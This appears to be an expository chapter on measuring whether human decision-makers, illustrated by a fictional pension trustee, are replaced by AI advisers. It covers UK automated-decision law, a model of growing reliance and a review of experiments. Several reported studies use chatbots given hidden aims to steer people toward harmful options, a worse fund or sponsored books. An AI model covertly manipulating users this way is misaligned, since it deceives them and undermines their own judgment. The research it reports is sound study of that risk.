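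The result changes a lot when we look only at applicants with low scores. Suppose 20 applicants in a hundred have low scores and the bank refuses 98% of them, while it refuses 30% of the others after looking at their finances. Averaged over all applicants, the bank's share under ResQu is about 74%, because it has real discretion over most of them. But for an applicant with a low score, the employee at the bank makes almost no difference.

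The United Kingdom has since rewritten its version of the rule. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* introduced, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers may also make regulations specifying when human involvement counts as meaningful. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. The change replaced a general ban with safeguards. For most solely automated decisions, an organisation must now inform people, hear their objections and let them contest the result or ask for a human to intervene.

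The same Act sets a much weaker standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A veto that nobody uses is such an opportunity. If Mara signed claims without reading them, her decisions could be solely automated under Article 22A, but they would not count as entirely automated if she did the same in an intelligence agency.

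The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out what "meaningful" human involvement requires in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The guidance expects a trained reviewer who has the authority to change the decision, considers the relevant data, and assesses each case in time to affect the outcome. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. In one example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The manager counts as meaningfully involved, regardless of whether managers ever decline to issue a warning.

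These criteria fit the unused veto. A Mara who studied every claim and always agreed with the adviser would be meaningfully involved, and one who signed without reading them would not, though a bare log would look the same for both. The ICO therefore wants organisations to record how the human took part. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes a similar earlier warning from the ICO that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. The burden falls on the organisation, which is more practical than asking a rejected claimant to prove what happened in Mara's office.

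The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Involvement happens while someone is making the decision, and it determines whether the decision was solely automated. Intervention is something a person can request after a solely automated decision has been made. So if Mara reviews a claim on Saturday that the system refused on Thursday, she may correct a mistake, but the refusal was still solely automated.

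Organisations' own descriptions are a poor guide to how much their reviewers do. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites a survey of AI adopters in which 84% reported checking automated outputs and 67% reported significant checking. It also notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support", and infers that fully automated decisions are uncommon because humans remain involved. The ICO's work on recruitment gives reason to doubt that inference. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers described their tools as supporting decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that humans often had no meaningful involvement.

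Regulators have an easier case when nobody reviewed a decision than they would against a company that employs people to click "approve". National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* describes a 2026 fine imposed under the EU rule on an unnamed online platform, which had deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings without any human assessing the cases. The fine is open to appeal and appears to be the €825 million penalty against Uber that Rijo (2026) mentions in *Explaining automated decision-making*.

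The British criteria are not yet final. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the regulator planned to publish the final version that summer, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still called the guidance forthcoming. Until the final version appears, the previous one remains available in the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The regulator must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Mondaq does not expect to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take that code into account, so its definition of meaningful involvement will matter more than the draft's.

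## Repeated advice and growing reliance

The British criteria, like most of the earlier tests, apply to one decision at a time. But Mara will head the fund for years, and the adviser will comment on every merger. An auditor could examine each merger decision, find nothing wrong, and fail to notice that Mara's judgment counts for less every year.

### How reliance builds up

Oberman, whose driver worked out a route that nobody had suggested, models this process with two equations. Time runs in rounds, and the adviser sends one message per round. Let xₜ be the state of the fund in round t, mₜ the message, and εₜ Mara's reliance, the share of her decisions that follow the advice by the compliance route. What happens next is

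xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ) T₀(xₜ) + εₜ M(xₜ, mₜ)

The sign ~ means that the next state is drawn at random from the mixture on the right. T₀ gives the probability of each next state if Mara does what she would have done anyway, and M gives the probabilities if she follows the message. With a reliance of 0.10, she follows the message one time in ten and otherwise acts on her own view.

Reliance itself grows and fades:

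εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) εₜ + η(mₜ)(1 − εₜ)

Here δ is the share of her reliance that fades in each round, and η(mₜ) is how strongly the message builds reliance. Flattering messages, for example, have a high η. The equation multiplies η(mₜ) by 1 − εₜ because a message can build reliance only in decisions she still makes herself. Oberman describes the equation as a deliberate caricature, simple enough to prove things about.

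Suppose her reliance starts at 0.10, nothing fades, and every message closes 5% of the remaining gap. The gap between her reliance and 1 is 0.90 at first, and each round leaves 95% of it, so after t rounds

εₜ = 1 − 0.9 × 0.95ᵗ

One message raises her reliance to 0.145, ten raise it to 0.46, and twenty to about 0.68. If 5% of her reliance also faded each round, it would reach 0.45 after twenty rounds and never pass 0.5.

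In this model, any message can build reliance, even one that recommends exactly what Mara would have done. Suppose the adviser predicts her choice on each of twenty mergers and recommends it. On average she complies on eight or nine of them and judges the rest herself. As before, an adviser that only predicts her choices passes the without-advice test, the reverse test and the criterion based on actual causes, so the tests flag none of the twenty mergers. On the twenty-first merger, the adviser recommends something she would have refused. The chance that she goes along with it is 0.68, up from 0.10 at the beginning.

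More generally, Oberman proves that a single check, made when someone starts using an adviser, can't by itself guarantee any useful limit on how much control she later loses, because the advice keeps changing the quantity that the check measured.

### What the principal can still secure

To measure what Mara has lost, Oberman asks how much value she can secure whatever the adviser says:

W(x, ε) = max over π of min over σ of V(π, σ)

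Here π is her plan for the decisions she makes herself, σ is the adviser's choice of messages, and V is the total value she gets by her own standards. For each plan, we find the messages that would be worst for her, and then pick the plan whose worst case is best. Her reliance stays fixed at ε during the calculation. Oberman defines her power as the family of these values, one for each set of aims she might have.

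Suppose a right decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and Mara would always be right by herself. The worst adviser would always recommend the wrong decision, so she can secure 1 − ε per merger. Over the twenty messages, that falls from 0.90 to 0.32. Yet she has received 1 on every merger, since every recommendation was the one she would have made. Oberman's overall index of loss gives the adviser credit for helping, and it is zero here. Only the secured value changes. "Kindness does not restore the guarantee," he writes, because the person could not resist if the kindness stopped.

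The idea comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never uses it. Some will find this too strict, since it means that anyone who trusts a good doctor has lost power to the doctor. But patients do accept the risk that the doctor will misuse that power, and they usually have reasons for thinking the risk small.

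Higher reliance can never raise the value the principal can secure. An adviser that controls 68% of her decisions can do at least as much harm as one that controls 10%, because it can imitate that adviser by recommending, on the extra 58%, whatever she was about to do. This assumes that the adviser can recommend any action open to her, which is realistic for a system that can write any text.

Even a little reliance can be very harmful when decisions are hard to undo. Suppose each round counts for 10% less than the one before, and the adviser controls 5% of her decisions. If a wrong decision loses only that round's value, she loses 5% of the total with the worst adviser. If a single wrong decision ruins everything afterwards, as in another of Oberman's examples, his formula gives a loss of about 31%. A merger is closer to the second case because a fund can seldom take its assets back.

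The model doesn't cover cases where people reason from advice, as the driver did. Mara either complies or does what she would have done anyway, and her plan π can't depend on the content of the messages. If it could, the adviser would also influence the decisions she makes herself, and ε would no longer measure all of the adviser's influence.

Leaving this out makes the model too pessimistic. A Mara who reads the messages can always ignore them, so she can secure at least as much as a Mara who can't use them. The two can secure the same amount when ε is 0, and also when ε is 1, because then none of her own plans takes effect. Oberman leaves open whether the amount the Mara who reads them can secure falls steadily between those two values. The model therefore fits the hurried Mara much better than the one who rang her actuary.

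### When growing trust is reasonable

Mara may also rely on the adviser more because she has learned that its advice is good. Oberman deliberately made reliance in the model independent of the quality of the advice, so that his results hold whether the advice is good or bad, but this leaves out the best reason to trust an adviser.

Let q be the chance that the adviser is right about a merger. At first Mara has no idea what q is and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so she expects an accuracy of 0.5. After n correct answers out of n, she should weight each value of q by qⁿ, the probability that it would produce such a record. Her expected accuracy is then

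∫ q · qⁿ dq / ∫ qⁿ dq = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

If an adviser has given s correct answers out of n, the estimated chance that its next answer is correct is (s + 1)/(n + 2). After twenty correct answers out of twenty, the estimate is 21/22, or about 95%. If a principal is right 80% of the time by herself, four correct answers out of four are enough to make the adviser the better bet, at 5/6 or about 83%.

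| Messages so far | Reliance in the model | Expected accuracy if all were right | Expected accuracy if half were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

A reasonable Mara would soon ignore an adviser that was right half the time, but in the model her reliance on it still grows. So growing reliance is a bad sign only if it would not fall again even if the advice got worse.

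Even reasonable trust reduces her say. If she is right 80% of the time and the adviser 95%, then with a reliance of 0.68 she can expect the right decision on about 90% of mergers, up from 80%. But she can secure it on only 26%, because a hostile adviser would make her wrong on every merger where she complies. The pensioners gain as long as the adviser performs as well as it has so far, but twenty good answers are weak evidence of what it will do after its supplier replaces the underlying model.

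Participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) changed their beliefs about an AI system's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as the formula recommends. People like this would be slow both to trust a good adviser and to give up on a bad one.

They also need to find out whether the advice was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. In one experiment, the assistant was right about the first four questions for some students and wrong about all four for others. On the fifth, it argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt surest of. Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67%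 gave in to the assistant that had been right and 21% to the one that had been wrong. Among those who got no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This partly supports Oberman, since without feedback the quality of past advice made no difference to reliance. But reliance didn't grow either. Trust was high from the first conversation and fell only when students saw evidence of mistakes. Five conversations in one sitting can't show what happens over years, but they suggest that 0.10 is a low starting point. If Mara started at 0.5 and nothing else changed, she would reach 0.82 after twenty messages.

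The assistant won over 42% of the students in conversation but 17% when it only stated an answer, so much of its influence came from its false arguments rather than from students simply complying.

### Trust built on agreement

Mara gets less feedback than most of these students. If she rejects a merger, nobody finds out how it would have gone. But she notices how often the adviser agrees with her, and Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, explain why this can be useful evidence of its accuracy. If she and the adviser make mistakes independently, an accurate adviser agrees with her more often than a poor one does. Suppose she is right 70% of the time. An adviser that is right 80% of the time will agree with her on 62% of mergers, while one that is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%.

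This reasoning fails if she and the adviser share mistakes, and twenty agreements in a row should make her suspect that they do. If she assumes their errors are independent, updating on those agreements gives the adviser an expected accuracy of about 92%, although nobody has checked any of its recommendations. But she is right 70% of the time, and even a perfect adviser would agree with her only when she was right, so it would agree twenty times in a row only about once in 1,250 tries. It is far more likely that the adviser shares her mistaken assumptions or has learned to predict her choices. An adviser that only predicts her choices is right exactly as often as she is.

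Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people notice the difference. Their 46 participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, in a task tuned so that they were right about 70% of the time, and then heard from one of four recorded advisers. The advisers were right on either 80% or 60% of trials, and separately agreed with the participant on either 80% or 60%. Without feedback, participants reported more trust in the advisers who agreed with them more often, and accuracy did not affect their reported trust. Both accuracy and agreement affected how far the advice moved their answers, but agreement had the larger effect. Participants who got feedback also favoured advisers who agreed with them, though accuracy mattered more to them than to participants without feedback.

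The inaccurate adviser that usually agreed did so slightly more often when the participant was wrong than when the participant was right, so its agreement should have made people less confident. People who are better at judging their own certainty would have an advantage here, since agreement on a question they are sure about is more informative than agreement on a guess. Park and colleagues add that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Advice that agrees with Mara can therefore raise her trust and make her less careful without changing any decision that an auditor would check.

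### The baseline after years of use

Oberman measures every later loss against T₀, what the person would have done by herself at the start. He lists this as a limitation because people lose skills they don't use. A driver who follows the directions for a year may no longer be able to find the route alone.

Two of the five baselines then give different answers. Suppose that after five years with the adviser, Mara can no longer make sense of a pension fund's accounts without help, and she rejects a merger on its recommendation. If we took the adviser away now, she would accept the merger. If she had never had an adviser, she would have sent the papers to her actuary, as she used to, and rejected it. The adviser therefore decided the outcome under the first baseline but made no difference under the second.

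Researchers who try to stop AI systems from causing side effects face the same choice. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) distinguishes an inaction baseline, in which the system has never acted, from a stepwise one, in which it has acted until now but does nothing at the current step. The first corresponds to Mara if she had never had an adviser, and the second to Mara if she lost her adviser today.

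The stepwise baseline understates slow change because each comparison starts from the end of the last step. In the earlier calculation, the first message adds 4.5 points to Mara's reliance and the twentieth adds 1.7, but all twenty together add 58. The inaction baseline measures the total, but it counts good changes as well as bad. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that a system held to this baseline should reverse its earlier effects as far as possible, even if doing so causes harm. For example, an adviser that had taught Mara to look at life tables would have to try to make her forget them.

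In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems and let some of them use an AI assistant, then took it away for the last three problems. In the better controlled of two such experiments, with 585 participants, those who lost the assistant solved 71% of these three problems, and those who never had it solved 77%. The session took about fifteen minutes, and some of this gap may come from annoyance at losing a tool without warning rather than from a loss of skill. Among those who had the assistant, people who had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%. They chose how to use it, so this difference may reflect existing differences between the two groups.

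Other results are milder. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used an AI assistant did no worse after losing it, and those with less education did modestly better than similar people who had never had it. So an adviser can also leave Mara more capable than she would have been without it, and she might then overrule advice that she would otherwise have followed.

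Mara as she is today is still the better baseline for judging who decided this merger. To find out whether years of advice have reduced her say, trustees need to compare her with a Mara who never had an adviser. Their records of her from the first day are not a substitute, because she would have gone on learning without one. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people with cheap access to AI help later solved 1.32 more puzzles per minute by themselves than they had at the start, while people without any AI improved by 1.95. The evidence for that gap is weak, but comparing the AI users only with their own first scores would have shown an improvement and missed any gap.

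## How to find out what a principal would have chosen

Mara decides on each merger only once, so nobody can observe both what she would choose with the adviser's report and what she would choose without it.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied a judge who sometimes saw an algorithm's recommendation. They write D(1) for the judge's decision on a case with the recommendation and D(0) for the decision on the same case without it. The court's record contains only one of these decisions for each case, but the without-advice test requires both.

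Deciding the same merger again without the report wouldn't show what Mara would have chosen had she never read it, because she now knows about the life tables. A colleague's decision would show only what the colleague would do. But researchers can study many people or many decisions and randomly assign the advice. The groups with and without advice are then alike on average in everything else, so the difference between their choices is the average effect of the advice.

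### From group shares to individual changes

Suppose researchers give the adviser's full report to a randomly chosen half of a large group of trustees. As in the invented experiment with four groups, 30% of those without the report reject the merger, and 70% of those with it do. The advice would then change the choices of at least 40% of the trustees.

Let a be the share of trustees who would reject either way, c the share who would reject only with the advice, and d the share who would reject only without it. The rest would accept either way. The experiment establishes two facts:

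a + d = 0.3

a + c = 0.7

The advice changes the choices of a share c + d of the trustees, and adding the two equations gives c + d = 1 − 2a. The experiment doesn't determine a, the share who would reject either way. It can be as low as 0 but no higher than 0.3, because these trustees are among the 30% who reject without advice. The share whose choice changed is therefore between 1 − 0.6 = 40% and 100%.

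| Reject either way | Accept either way | Reject only with the advice | Reject only without it | Choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 15% | 15% | 55% | 15% | 70% |
| 0% | 0% | 70% | 30% | 100% |

All three rows produce the same experimental results. In general, if a share p of trustees reject without the advice and a share q reject with it, the share whose choice the advice changed lies between |q − p| and the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. If half the trustees reject in each group, the advice may have changed nobody's choice, everybody's, or any share in between.

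The last row of the table is far-fetched, since 30% of the trustees would have to accept the merger because the report recommended rejecting it. If nobody reacts like this, the answer is exactly 40%. We made the same assumption in the earlier calculations with a hundred mornings. It is plausible for most advisers, but we can't check it with these data. Even without this assumption, the without-advice test should count only changes towards the recommendation, so the relevant share is c, which lies between 40% and 70%. If a trustee rejected the merger after reading the report, the chance that the report made the difference is between 57% (40/70) and 100%.

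Researchers can narrow the range if they know something that predicts people's choices. Suppose half the trustees are actuaries. Among the actuaries, 55% reject without the report and 95% reject with it. Among the others, the shares are 5% and 45%. The overall shares are still 30% and 70%. But because 55% and 95% add up to 150%, at least 50% of the actuaries must reject either way, so the report changed the choices of at most 50% of them. It also changed the choices of at most 5% + 45% = 50% of the others. The range for the whole group is now 40% to 50%.

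### Four designs

Researchers can try to recover the missing decision in four ways.

| Design | What researchers learn | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Record a choice, then show the advice | Two choices by the same person on the same case | People may form a judgment they would not otherwise have formed |
| Withhold the advice at random | The average difference the advice makes | People still remember earlier advice |
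| Reverse the advice at random | How many people follow whatever they are told | Somebody has to give bad advice |
| Ask people afterwards | The reasons people give | The advice has already changed what they know |

### Recording a choice before the advice

If Mara writes down her choice before she reads the report and chooses again afterwards, the trustees have two choices by the same person on the same merger. They can count the changes instead of working out a range. This suits the hurried Mara, who would write down her first leaning, "accept".

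Having principals write down a considered choice before they get advice doesn't suit the Mara who would have signed the file without reading it. To make that choice, she would have to open the file, find the life tables and decide to reject the merger. The record would then show that she had reached her own conclusion before any advice arrived, although without the experiment she would have reached none. First answers can also be careless if people know that advice is coming, and people sometimes change their minds on a second look without any advice.

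*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 233 participants. Each considered three imaginary situations, all involving either money or personal difficulties such as conflicts. In each situation, one option was best and three were harmful. Participants rated the options, talked to one of three AI agents and rated the options again. The neutral agent tried to help them. One manipulative agent had a hidden aim of steering them, and the other had the same kind of aim plus a set of established psychological tactics.

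In the financial situations, 61.4% of choices moved to a harmful option after a conversation with the simpler manipulative agent, 59.6% after one with the agent that had the tactics, and 28.3% after one with the neutral agent. (These figures come from the paper's results; its abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent.) Another 31.7% of choices moved to the best option with the neutral agent, so about 60% changed even though this agent had no hidden aim. The study had no group that answered twice without a conversation, so we can't tell how many of those choices would have changed anyway.

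The comparison between agents is more informative. Second thoughts should be equally common in all three groups, so the gap of about 33 points between the simpler manipulative agent and the neutral one is due to the hidden aim. But this compares one adviser with another, as when we asked what Mara would have done with a different competent adviser. It doesn't show what people would have chosen without advice, or separate the reasons route from the compliance route, because each agent could argue and recommend in the same conversation. The choices were also imaginary, so nobody lost money by choosing badly.

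### Withholding advice from a judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a trial in real courtrooms in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge must decide soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signature or require a cash deposit. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. A random draw determined whether the judge received the recommendation. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests and uses interim data, so its results may change.

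The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so it influenced the judge a little on average. The share of individual decisions it changed could be much larger. If the judge would have agreed in 70% of cases without the recommendation and 75.6% with it, the recommendation changed somewhere between 6% and 54% of the decisions.

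Ben-Michael and colleagues also wanted to know whether the recommendations improved the judge's decisions, but nobody can observe what a person required to pay cash bail would have done if released on a signature. Suppose each group has a hundred cases, and the same unknown number of people in each would commit no new crime if released on a signature. If the judge releases 62 of those people on a signature without the recommendations and 60 with them, the judge must have required cash bail unnecessarily in two more cases with the recommendations, whatever the unknown number is. The random draw makes that number the same in both groups on average, so the researchers can calculate the difference in errors without knowing the total number of errors in either group.

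They found no significant difference. They also found that following the algorithm alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than leaving the decision to the judge, so replacing the judge with the algorithm would probably have made the decisions in this trial worse.

The agreement figures are relevant to the without-advice test, with silence as the baseline, but only as an average. They don't show whether the judge learned something from the risk scores or simply complied with the recommendation, because the judge received both together and either route would raise the agreement rate. To separate the two, researchers would need further groups in which the judge got only the scores or only the recommendation.

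A judge who has seen many of these recommendations may also think differently in cases without one. The analysis assumes that the draw in one case doesn't affect the decision in another, and the researchers used only first arrests to make this more credible. Mara's case is harder because withholding today's report doesn't remove what she learned from earlier ones.

The fund also has far fewer mergers than the court has arrests. Suppose Mara decides twenty mergers, ten with advice and ten without, and the true chances that she rejects one are 70% and 30%. The standard error of the difference is

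√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 10) ≈ 0.20

An estimate of 40 points would then be compatible with anything from no effect to 80 points. Withholding reports also costs money, an average of 2 million per report for the fund in the earlier example with the adviser that is right 80% of the time.

### Reversing the advice

If a study uses only a good adviser, we can't tell whether people follow it because its advice is good or because they would follow any advice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) therefore randomly chose which of two funds a chatbot promoted.

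Participants first chose how much of 100 units to invest in an index fund in each of six rounds. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and fund B charged 6 units and 3%. For someone who invests x units per round, the final value is proportional to

(x − charge per purchase) × (1 − final fee)

With 45 units, this gives 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 for fund A and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 for fund B. With 100 units, it gives 89.2 for A and 91.2 for B. Regardless of how the index performs, fund A is better for anyone who invests up to 66 units, and fund B is better for anyone who invests more. The researchers therefore knew which fund was right for each participant without knowing how much risk that person would accept.

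One group of 300 investors chose without advice. Another 600 talked to a chatbot that the experiment presented simply as an AI adviser, with no link to a bank. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer investors subtly towards one fund and never reveal this, and they didn't tell the investors about the instruction. These are the shares of investors who chose the better fund:

| Investors | No advice | Chatbot promotes the better fund | Chatbot promotes the worse fund |
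|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.7% | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Those who invested 67 units or more | 87.7% | 95.0% | 48.4% |
| Those who invested 66 units or fewer | 28.1% | 74.4% | 15.8% |

The first two columns of figures compare the chatbot's recommendation with silence, and the last two compare it with the opposite recommendation. Among all investors, the share choosing the better fund is 52.8 points higher when the chatbot promotes that fund than when it promotes the worse one. If nobody does the opposite of what the chatbot suggests, 34.4% choose the better fund whatever it promotes, 12.8% choose the worse one whatever it promotes, and 52.8% follow it. Without that assumption, the share whose choice depends on which fund it promotes lies between 53% and 78%.

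The investors who put in 67 units or more show why comparing advice with no advice isn't enough. They chose well on their own, and good advice improved their choices by only 7 points, so from that comparison alone we would have concluded that the chatbot hardly affected them. But when it promoted the worse fund, fewer than half chose the better one. At least 46.6% of these investors would have chosen differently had the chatbot promoted the other fund.

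We would expect this pattern if many of them signed files without reading them. As the earlier calculation for Mara suggested, we learn little from comparing choices with and without advice when both the principal and the adviser are usually right. But the result doesn't prove that investors stopped thinking, because someone who weighed a misleading argument about fees and found it convincing would also have switched.

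Greubel and colleagues can't say how much of the effect was compliance, and they state that their design doesn't identify a causal mechanism. A language model classified about 91% of the AI conversations as mentioning the funds' costs, and the chatbots usually made a clear recommendation as well. The researchers told another group of investors that the chatbot belonged to their bank and warned them that the bank could gain from their choice. This made no significant difference, so warning people about an adviser's interests may do little to keep them from following its advice.

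Trustees could hardly reverse the advice on a real merger, because Mara might act on it. They could instead give her old mergers with the names changed and some of the recommendations reversed. But she might take more care in a drill than on a busy Thursday, and the result would also depend on how well written the false reports were.

### Promoting books at random

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The researchers designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so participants choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

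Of the participants who used a search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not a significant difference. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% chose one. The results were similar for all five language models they tested.

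The 34.4-point gap between the two chatbots can't be attributed to the recommendation alone, because the persuasive chatbot also changed what readers learned about the books. It attached more warnings to books without a sponsor and often described them in a few flat words. These tactics predicted success better than praise for the sponsored books did. Salvi and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the tactics caused the choices, because the models chose their tactics during each conversation.

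A reader who avoids a book because of a warning has weighed what the chatbot told her. Much of the effect may therefore have come through readers' own reasoning about facts the chatbot selected, as in the merger report that left out the savings on fees. The experiment shows that the persuasion changed many choices, but it doesn't distinguish readers who weighed a slanted description from readers who just took the chatbot's suggestion.

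### Asking people afterwards

Salvi and colleagues also asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or steering. In the group with the persuasive chatbot, 22.3% said they had. Yet at least 34.4% of the group chose a sponsored book that they would not have chosen with the neutral chatbot. Even if everyone who noticed the steering was in that 34.4%, at least 12% of the group changed their choice without noticing anything, and trustees who relied on people's own reports would miss them.

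People's answers about how much advice influenced them are somewhat informative. In the Bayreuth experiment, investors rated the influence of advice from a chatbot at 3.39 out of 5 on average, and that of advice from another participant without special training at 2.83. The chatbot's advice did change choices more. Participants may therefore have some sense of how much advice influences people like them, without being able to tell whether it changed their own decision.

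It is even harder for Mara. If the trustees ask whether she would have rejected the merger without the report, she has to imagine not knowing about the life tables. She may sincerely reply that she would have found them, since the flaw looks obvious once someone has pointed it out. Her answer would be better evidence of her confidence than of what she would have chosen.

People's behavior after they learn about the influence is also hard to interpret. Salvi and colleagues let participants exchange their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 points in the persuasion groups. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction, because people who had merely gone along should have given up their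 books more readily. That is reasonable, but most people in every group preferred the dollar, so the test could easily have missed a difference. The test also measures approval afterwards, which can't settle who made the choice.

The trustees would do better to ask Mara why she rejected the merger. If she was hurried, she could only say that the adviser had recommended rejecting it, whereas if she had rung her actuary, she could explain how the pension debts compared with the savings. Her answer doesn't reveal what she would have done without the advice, but it helps show how the advice influenced her decision. The trustees should ask soon, because by Saturday a hurried Mara may have read the report and learned its reasons.

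### What chatbot conversations can show

Companies that run chatbots have records of millions of conversations in which people ask for advice. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude, an AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. A language model first filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe", without the researchers reading individual users' messages. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human ratings.

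The ratings cover three ways a conversation might disempower a user. It might leave the user with false beliefs, substitute the AI's value judgments for the user's, or hand the AI decisions and actions that depend on the user's values. The third is closest to replacement. Asking whether to send a message now is rated mild, and handing over decisions in many areas of life is rated severe.

The most common severe category was potential for false beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Each of the other two severe categories occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The study also rated circumstances that might make people more susceptible, such as treating the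 AI as an authority or depending on it, and found severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations.

Some of the conversations plainly show delegation. Users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner, got complete messages with instructions about when to send them, and came back for the next one. These conversations contain the request and the advice but seldom the decision, because the user sends the message, or doesn't, somewhere else. They also don't show what the user would have written alone. Identical conversations could come from a user who would have sent much the same message anyway, one who would have sent nothing, and one who collected ten suggestions and used none of them. Even ResQu, which doesn't take people's reasons into account, needs a record of what they decided.

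The study therefore measures mainly the potential for disempowerment. It also looked for signs that this potential had been realised, and found signs of users acting on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and regretting actions, such as sending a message the AI had written, in 0.018%. Some of these users said that a message "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Regret is some evidence about the counterfactual, but it comes only from people who changed their minds and returned to say so, so the researchers regard these rates as probable minimums.

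Satisfied users may also have delegated the most. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential were rated favourably more often than average. Such conversations also seem to have become more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, although the researchers don't know whether people's behaviour changed or different people began to leave ratings.

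A few conversations provide more of the evidence required for the without-advice test because they show what the person had chosen before getting advice. For example, someone might paste in a finished draft or write "I'm going to refuse, unless you see a problem". Researchers could look for these earlier choices and compare them with what the person later reports doing. They would learn little about people who begin by asking what to do, who are the most likely to be replaced as the decision-maker.

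### Evidence about a single decision

When Mara signs the unread file, the trustees can't observe that she would otherwise have found the life tables, but they don't need to know this to conclude that her assessment played no part. The equations for that case used W for whether she worked through the file and R for whether she reached her own conclusion to reject. Either event would have happened in her office that afternoon and left traces.

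Suppose the fund's system shows that the recommendation arrived at 2.00, Mara sent her instruction at 2.03, and nobody had opened the file by then. If she had no other copy and hadn't discussed the merger with anyone, W and R are both 0, and the recommendation settled the decision. This is true regardless of what she would have done with a free afternoon and no adviser.

Calling the case preemption also assumes that she would have rejected the merger anyway, which the trustees can only estimate. They might look at whether she was free that afternoon, whether she used to read such files before she had an adviser, and whether she had turned down other funds with old life tables.

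Leaving the file closed is stronger evidence that Mara didn't study it than opening it is that she did. Ten minutes on forty pages is fifteen seconds a page, and she could leave the file open during lunch. A call to her actuary about the life tables is better evidence that she studied it, as is a note comparing the pension debts with the savings. A note that repeats the adviser's summary word for word shows only that she copied it.

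The best evidence is a draft judgment she wrote after reading the file but before seeing the recommendation, because it shows that she had formed her own view. If she drafted a rejection and the adviser also recommended rejecting the merger, the trustees still don't know whether she would have followed the adviser if it had recommended approval. To find out, they need to look at other mergers where her draft and the recommendation differed. If she switched every time without recording a new reason, she was probably also deferring when she and the adviser agreed. If she sometimes kept to her draft, and could explain the times she didn't, her agreement is better evidence that she judged the case herself.

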